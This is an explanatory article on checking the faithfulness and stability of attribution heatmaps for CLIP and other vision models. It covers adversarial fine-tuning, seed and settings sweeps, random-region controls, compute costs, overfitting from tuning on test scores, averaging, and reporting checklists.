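where η is a small constant. This favours maps with a few large entries. If η is negligible, the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) costs 1 and the gradient (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) costs 2, although both have the same length. The method they actually use minimises an upper bound that does not involve the text.

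On 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, fine-tuning changed how often the brightest point fell on the object:

| Explainer | Original CLIP (%) | Fine-tuned CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 25.77 | 71.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00 | 73.98 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 | 87.40 |

The gradient map improved greatly, while Grad-ECLIP's map barely improved. A tidier gradient map is expected, since the training comes close to penalising untidy gradients. The better localization is more interesting because the training objective does not refer to objects. However, localization did not improve in every use. When Gong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings, Grad-CAM hit the object about as often with either encoder (33.29 and 33.59 percent). Fine-tuning also did not fully remove the outlier patches from the attention maps.

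The fine-tuned model also makes different predictions. With the larger ViT-L/14, average accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet fell from 72.95 percent to 70.11 with the weakest training and 60.99 with the strongest. On the EuroSAT satellite images, it fell from 62.65 percent to 31.61 even with the weakest training. ImageNet accuracy changed much less, from 74.90 percent to 75.92 with the weakest training and 70.88 with the strongest, which makes sense because the fine-tuning used ImageNet.

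Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, compared the maps of the original CLIP directly with those of adversarially trained versions. Their maps explain the match between a photograph and an embedding predicted from a brain scan of someone looking at it. They made them by occlusion, adding up the results for six patch widths from 3 to 65 pixels. The models were FARE, whose training resembles that of Gong and colleagues, and TeCoA, which also uses the names of the classes. The numbers 2 and 4 stand for weaker and stronger training. For the first volunteer, the agreement with the original CLIP's maps was:

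| Model | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top 1% of pixels | Overlap of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 0.414 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| FARE-4 | 0.333 | 0.062 | 0.260 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.268 | 0.040 | 0.239 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.254 | 0.037 | 0.233 |

Overlap is the number of pixels that both maps select, divided by the number that at least one selects. Random maps would score about 0.005 for the top 1 percent and 0.11 for the top 20 percent, so the maps are only loosely related. Stronger training moved the maps further from the original. The correlation also varied between photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and was negative for some.

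Some of this difference may have sources other than CLIP's image encoder. Bok and colleagues trained a separate brain decoder for every model, so each map explains a match with a different prediction. They do not report how well the maps agree when two decoders are trained for the same CLIP model. The maps were also almost uniform, as measured by entropy, so small differences may decide which pixels reach the top 1 percent. Still, Gong and colleagues held the text encoder fixed and also found that adversarial training changes attribution maps substantially.

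As with the adversarially trained classifiers of Bansal and colleagues, the steadier map describes a different model and can be wrong about the original. Let model A be f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂) and model B be f = x₁. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.1. B's gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so its map is perfectly stable. A's gradient for x₂ is 10 cos(100x₂), which swings between −10 and 10 as x₂ changes by about 0.03. A's map is correct even though it looks like noise, because A is sensitive to tiny changes in x₂. Anyone who used B's map to explain A would wrongly conclude that x₂ has no effect.

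If the original CLIP relies on fine texture in the background and training removes that reliance, the new model's map will correctly leave out the background, but the original model will still use it. A user who wants the steadier map therefore has to make the predictions with the new model too, and check that it is still accurate enough for the job, which it probably isn't for satellite images.

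## How to check a single map

Published rankings of explainers average over many images and change with the model and the test. Someone with one CLIP heatmap can learn more by testing it on its own photograph and text. Most of the checks change one thing at a time and compare the resulting maps, so they don't require knowing the true map.

The numbers in this example are invented. A photograph shows a dog leaping for a frisbee in a park. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and gives it a similarity of 0.300 to "a photo of a dog". The explainer, a variant of RISE, applies thousands of random masks, hiding each patch with probability ½ each time. A patch's score is the average similarity when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden.

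The user compares two maps by their ten highest-scoring patches. Overlap here is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

| Patches shared | Overlap | Random pairs that share at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | about 4 in a million |
| 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 2/18 = 0.11 | 66% |

Two random sets share about two patches on average, for an overlap of about 0.11. One random pair in ten overlaps by 0.25 or more, which is over twice the average. High scores in real maps also tend to clump together, which makes large accidental overlaps more common than in the table.

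### State the question and fix the settings that define it

A map of the similarity to "a photo of a dog" shows which patches raise that similarity. To find out why CLIP scored "dog" above "wolf", the user needs a map of the difference between the two similarities. A patch of fur may score close to zero on that map because it contributes about equally to both. To find out whether the result depended on the grass, the user can hide the grass and rerun the model without making a map.

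Next, the user writes down the settings that change what the map measures, which in the example are the fill value (grey) and the share of patches hidden (half). Recording them before looking at any map removes the temptation to pick the fill that gives the nicest picture.

### Raise the counts, then repeat over seeds

The number of masks only limits numerical error. If the similarity varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.02, a patch's score from n masks has a standard error of about

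2 × 0.02/√n

The standard error of a patch's score is 0.0013 with 1,000 masks and 0.0006 with 4,000. If the true scores of the patches ranked tenth and eleventh differ by 0.001, they will appear in the wrong order about one time in eight, even with 4,000 masks. It is therefore normal for some patches near the cutoff to move in or out of the top ten between runs.

The user can tell when the map has settled by comparing two runs with different seeds at each mask count. Comparing a run of 2,000 masks with its own first 1,000 would exaggerate the agreement, because half of the masks are the same. If the two runs share five top patches at 1,000 masks, seven at 2,000, and eight at both 4,000 and 8,000, the user can choose 4,000. Integrated Gradients has no seed, so the user compares a run with one that has many more steps. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, 200 steps come within 1 percent of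 the result for 2,000.

Suppose the user runs three more seeds, for a total of five. The overlap between pairs of seeds ranges from 0.54 to 0.82 and averages 0.67, and the same seven patches rank in the top ten for all five seeds. The user can report this about the seven patches but should not interpret the others individually.

### Sweep the remaining settings

The user declares the range of the sweep in advance, because a range chosen afterwards could leave out the settings that change the map. Here the range covers three fills (grey, the photograph's average colour and a blurred copy) and three levels of hiding (30, 50 and 70 percent of patches).

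The baseline for the sweep is the overlap between seeds, 0.67, rather than 1. If the maps with 30 and 70 percent hidden have seven or eight top patches in common with the original, the user can say that changing the hidden share within this range made no difference beyond random variation.

Suppose the blurred fill leaves only four shared patches, all on the dog's head. That is a much larger change than a new seed causes, so the user should report a map for each fill. The head ranks high in both maps, but the grass ranks high only with the grey fill, perhaps because grey patches remove the grass's colour while blurring keeps it green. Or CLIP may be reacting to the grey squares themselves. These two maps can't show which explanation is right.

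### Change the text

Changing the text takes little extra computation with this explainer, because the user can store the embeddings of the masked photographs and compare them with each new text. Using the same masks for every text also means that differences between the maps are not caused by different random seeds.

Suppose the map for "a picture of a dog" shares nine top patches with the original map, and the map for "a photo of a frisbee" shares three. The original map then depends more on the object than on the wording. But suppose the map for "a photo of a car" shares six, although the picture contains no car. Those six patches apparently raise the similarity to both texts, perhaps because hiding them makes the picture look less like a photograph of anything. The user can subtract the "car" map from the "dog" map. For this explainer, the result is exactly the map of the difference between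 the two similarities, and only high scores in this new map are evidence about "dog" as opposed to "car".

Some explainers alter the text embedding before they draw the map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) does this with a projection, but in its removal tests, it scores partly blurred images against the original text. Testing against the original text is right because the user wants to explain CLIP's score for that text.

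### Compare with random regions and hide the highlighted one

A map that passes these checks may still highlight patches that barely affect the similarity score. To test this, the user can hide the ten highest-ranked patches and measure how much the score falls. Because the map was made with grey masks, hiding the patches with a blur instead makes the test more independent of the map.

The fall in similarity needs a comparison, since hiding any ten patches damages the picture. Shifting the highlighted region around the grid, wrapping it at the edges, gives 48 other positions to compare. This is a better control than ten scattered patches if the highlighted ones form a clump. Suppose the similarity falls by 0.045 for the highlighted region and by 0.004 to 0.030 for the shifted copies. Hiding the highlighted region would then have lowered the similarity more than hiding the same shape anywhere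 else. If the fall had been 0.015, in the middle of that range, the map would have done no better than chance at finding a region that matters.

A small drop can also mean that other patches supply the same evidence, as when two wheels of a car are visible. The user should therefore also show CLIP only the highlighted region and compare the result with those for the shifted copies.

A blob at the centre of the image is another useful control, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored such a blob as if it were the map for every ImageNet photograph. Its localization accuracy was 48.9 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

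### The cost in model runs

| Step in the example | Runs of the image encoder |
|---|---|
| Two seeds, up to 8,000 masks each | 16,000 |
| Three more seeds, 4,000 masks each | 12,000 |
| Eight other combinations of fill and hidden share | 32,000 |
| Three other texts | 0 |
| Intact photograph; hiding and isolating 49 regions | 99 |
| Total | 60,099 |

This procedure is fast enough to use on one important map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, takes 6.71 seconds per image with 2,208 samples for a ViT-B/16 on one graphics card. At that rate, the whole procedure takes about three minutes.

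Grad-ECLIP needs only one forward and one backward pass per map and uses no random seed, so the 99 masking runs would take up most of the computation. Integrated Gradients takes 2,600 forward and 2,600 backward passes with three baselines at 200 steps each and one check at 2,000 steps.

Measuring stability under small changes to the image takes more computation, because every changed image needs a new map. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses ten samples to measure maximum sensitivity. At 4,000 masks per map, ten samples would add 40,000 model runs.

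Published compute figures may leave out the evaluation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), which tests its explainer on CLIP ViT-L/14, counts the model calls used to produce a map but not those used to compute the insertion and deletion curves.

### Tuning on the score that is later reported

Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 20 scores will exceed the true value by about 0.019 on average, so a researcher who picks that setting and reports the same score will usually overstate how good it is.

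The same can happen with a single photograph if the user makes nine maps and keeps the one whose highlighted region causes the largest fall. That fall is the best of nine attempts, so the comparison with the shifted regions is no longer fair.

Research on locating objects with classifiers shows how much this can matter. Between 2016 and 2019, reported localization accuracy rose from 43.6 to 48.7 percent on ImageNet and from 49.4 to 62.3 percent on a set of bird photographs. Choe and colleagues found that some of the papers had chosen settings on the test images, and one had chosen a threshold by looking at a few examples. They then tuned every method with 30 random trials of its settings on separate labelled images. The five newer methods they compared scored 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM, averaged over three datasets and three architectures. These methods also change how the classifier is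 trained, and the scores measure localization rather than faithfulness, but choosing settings on the test images can inflate a faithfulness score in the same way.

The most direct remedy is to tune the settings on separate images. Choe and colleagues found that settings that did well on their tuning images generally did well on the test images too, with rank correlations mostly above 0.9. But tuning images can come with information that a user would not have, such as hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that localization performance dropped significantly when models and thresholds were chosen without such boxes (*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*).

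*Playing the Network Backward* applies a strict version of this protocol to attribution maps. It searched 2,021 configurations of its own and rival explainers on 50 images, then evaluated the selected ones once on 565 others, with confidence intervals. Its own explainer, a generalised form of LRP, shows what a single selection score can do on ViT-B/16:

| Configuration | Attribution inside the object | Output during early deletion (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
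|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned reference | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Selected for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

Selecting for localization made the maps less faithful by the removal test and more than four times as sensitive to small changes.

Separate test images do not prevent this, so researchers should also report several tests. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, kept one configuration for every dataset because it found that other settings improved individual scores but none consistently improved all of them. *NObSP* (2026) also argues that no measure is neutral between families of explainers, and it states each measure's bias where relevant.

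More tests help only if each can separate good maps from random ones. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched for the text-classifier explanations with the best removal scores, then scored them on four other measures. These explanations did well on three, which is evidence against the idea that optimising a score always makes it a bad measure, but a random explanation scored best on the fourth.

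Good removal scores can also come from the model rather than the map. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wrapped text classifiers in simple algorithms that changed how the classifiers behaved on masked texts. This made the scores nearly perfect, although predictions and explanations for the original texts stayed the same.

Finally, a paper should show the spread across settings for each image. As Bansal and colleagues found, averages over a dataset can hide it.

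### Automated selection and selection by eye

Some tools choose the settings automatically. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) searches a grid of settings for the best removal score on the user's own data. In a test on CT scans, using a ResNet-50 that detects liver tumours, tuning also increased the share of the attribution that fell on the liver for most explainers, especially LIME and KernelSHAP, where the choice of superpixels mattered most. This check is useful because the tuning didn't use the liver outlines, but it measures only localization.

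*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) used models closer to CLIP, because they match social media posts to fact-checked claims by cosine similarity. Its tool searches 11 explainers and their settings for the best average of faithfulness and plausibility, where plausibility is agreement with words that people had marked. A guided search found a configuration as good as the one found by an exhaustive search, and took 14 trials instead of 35 and 0.38 hours instead of 1.11.

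Plausibility has most of the influence on the average because it varied more across the 11 explainers, from 0.354 to 0.675, while faithfulness ranged only from 0.927 to 0.967. Occlusion ranked first although two other explainers had higher faithfulness. Kriš and colleagues also don't describe separate data for the final scores, so the winning scores may be somewhat too high.

Automating the choice of explainer settings makes it repeatable, but someone still has to choose the criterion to optimize. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found the same problem in training methods that use explanations to guide a model. Which method looked best could depend on whether the selection criterion was robustness, plausibility or faithfulness.

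Choosing a map by eye is quick and can catch an obvious fault, such as a blank map. But it favours maps that look like the object, and two people may choose differently. The choice can also conflict with a score, such as the share of attribution that falls inside the object. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that a higher temperature spread the map into the surroundings, and describes this as visually more informative in some cases. But raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 cut the share inside the object from 0.723 to 0.461.

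### Averaging over settings

Averaging avoids having to pick one map. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, proved that it helps in a limited sense. For any measure that is an average squared error, such as infidelity,

error of the average map = average error of the maps − disagreement between the maps

Disagreement here means the maps' average squared distance from the average map, calculated using the measure. The average map is therefore at least as good as a typical map, but it can be worse than the best one.

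If f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, infidelity is the squared distance from the correct map, (1, 1, 1). The maps (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have an error of 2, and their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has an error of 1.5. Feature 3, which both maps missed, contributes 1 of that 1.5. If one map is correct and the other is (0, 0, 0), their average has an error of 0.75, while the correct map alone has an error of 0.

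Decker and colleagues found this on five classifiers. The plain average of seven explainers always had a higher infidelity than the best individual explainer, though sometimes by very little. They then optimised the weights for each image using 50 random changes to it, and tested the weighted average on 200 new changes. It beat each individual explainer on all five classifiers. On ResNet-18, the weighted averages also beat each individual explainer when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average instead of the blurred values used for tuning.

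The same method was applied to six versions of LIME, which combined two kinds of region with three levels of sparsity. Sparser versions received more weight when the object was small, so the best setting depended on the photograph. Optimising the weights for each photograph accounts for this, but it also means that maps of different photographs combine the explainers in different proportions.

Averaging maps can hide disagreement between them. If one patch scores 0.8 with a grey fill and 0 with a blurred one, and another scores 0.4 with both, their averages are equal, so the user also needs a map of the spread. Averaging over seeds is safe, but averaging over fills or baselines gives a score for a mixture of them, which may not be what the user set out to measure.

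### Reporting checklists and toolkits

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions. The last column applies it to the invented example:

| Item | What to report | Dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, its training and the output explained | CLIP ViT-B/32; similarity to "a photo of a dog" |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | 49 patches; signed scores, no smoothing |
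| R3 | Baseline or reference | Grey fill |
| R4 | Meaning of a missing feature | Each patch hidden with probability ½ |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | Independent random masks |
| R6 | Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Scores need not sum to the change in similarity |
| R7 | Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | 4,000 masks; seven patches stable over five seeds |
| R8 | A check with random weights or shuffled labels | Not yet done |
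| R9 | At least one faithfulness and one stability measure | Fall of 0.045 against at most 0.030; stability under image changes not yet measured |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Grey patches look unnatural; other patches may supply the same evidence |

The checklist helps find gaps, but completing it does not make a map faithful. It has no item for which data the researchers used to choose the settings, so a study with circular tuning could complete every item. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the fill value, which a reader would need to compare it with other scores. For CLIP, a report should also include the results for other texts.

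Open toolkits can do much of the measurement. Quantus, which Sarpong and Commey recommend, is a Python package with more than 30 measures but no datasets of its own, according to *XAI-Units* (2025). *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists six groups of measures in Quantus: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic measures. Quantus also includes a method from *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) that compares a map's score with that of the inverted map.

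Among other toolkits, Captum and Xplique supply explainers for the programming libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, and Saliency-Bench supplies datasets and measures. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that most toolkits focus on localization, so a user who wants to test faithfulness has to select measures of it deliberately. XAI-Units pairs explainers with models whose behaviour is known, so a user can tell whether the explainer caused a bad score.

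The measures have settings too. For Faithfulness Correlation, for example, *VARSHAP* specifies 100 runs, subsets of six features and a black or uniform fill. *Learn to Rank* handles the fill well by averaging its main results over black, average-colour and blurred images and giving the scores for each separately in its appendix.
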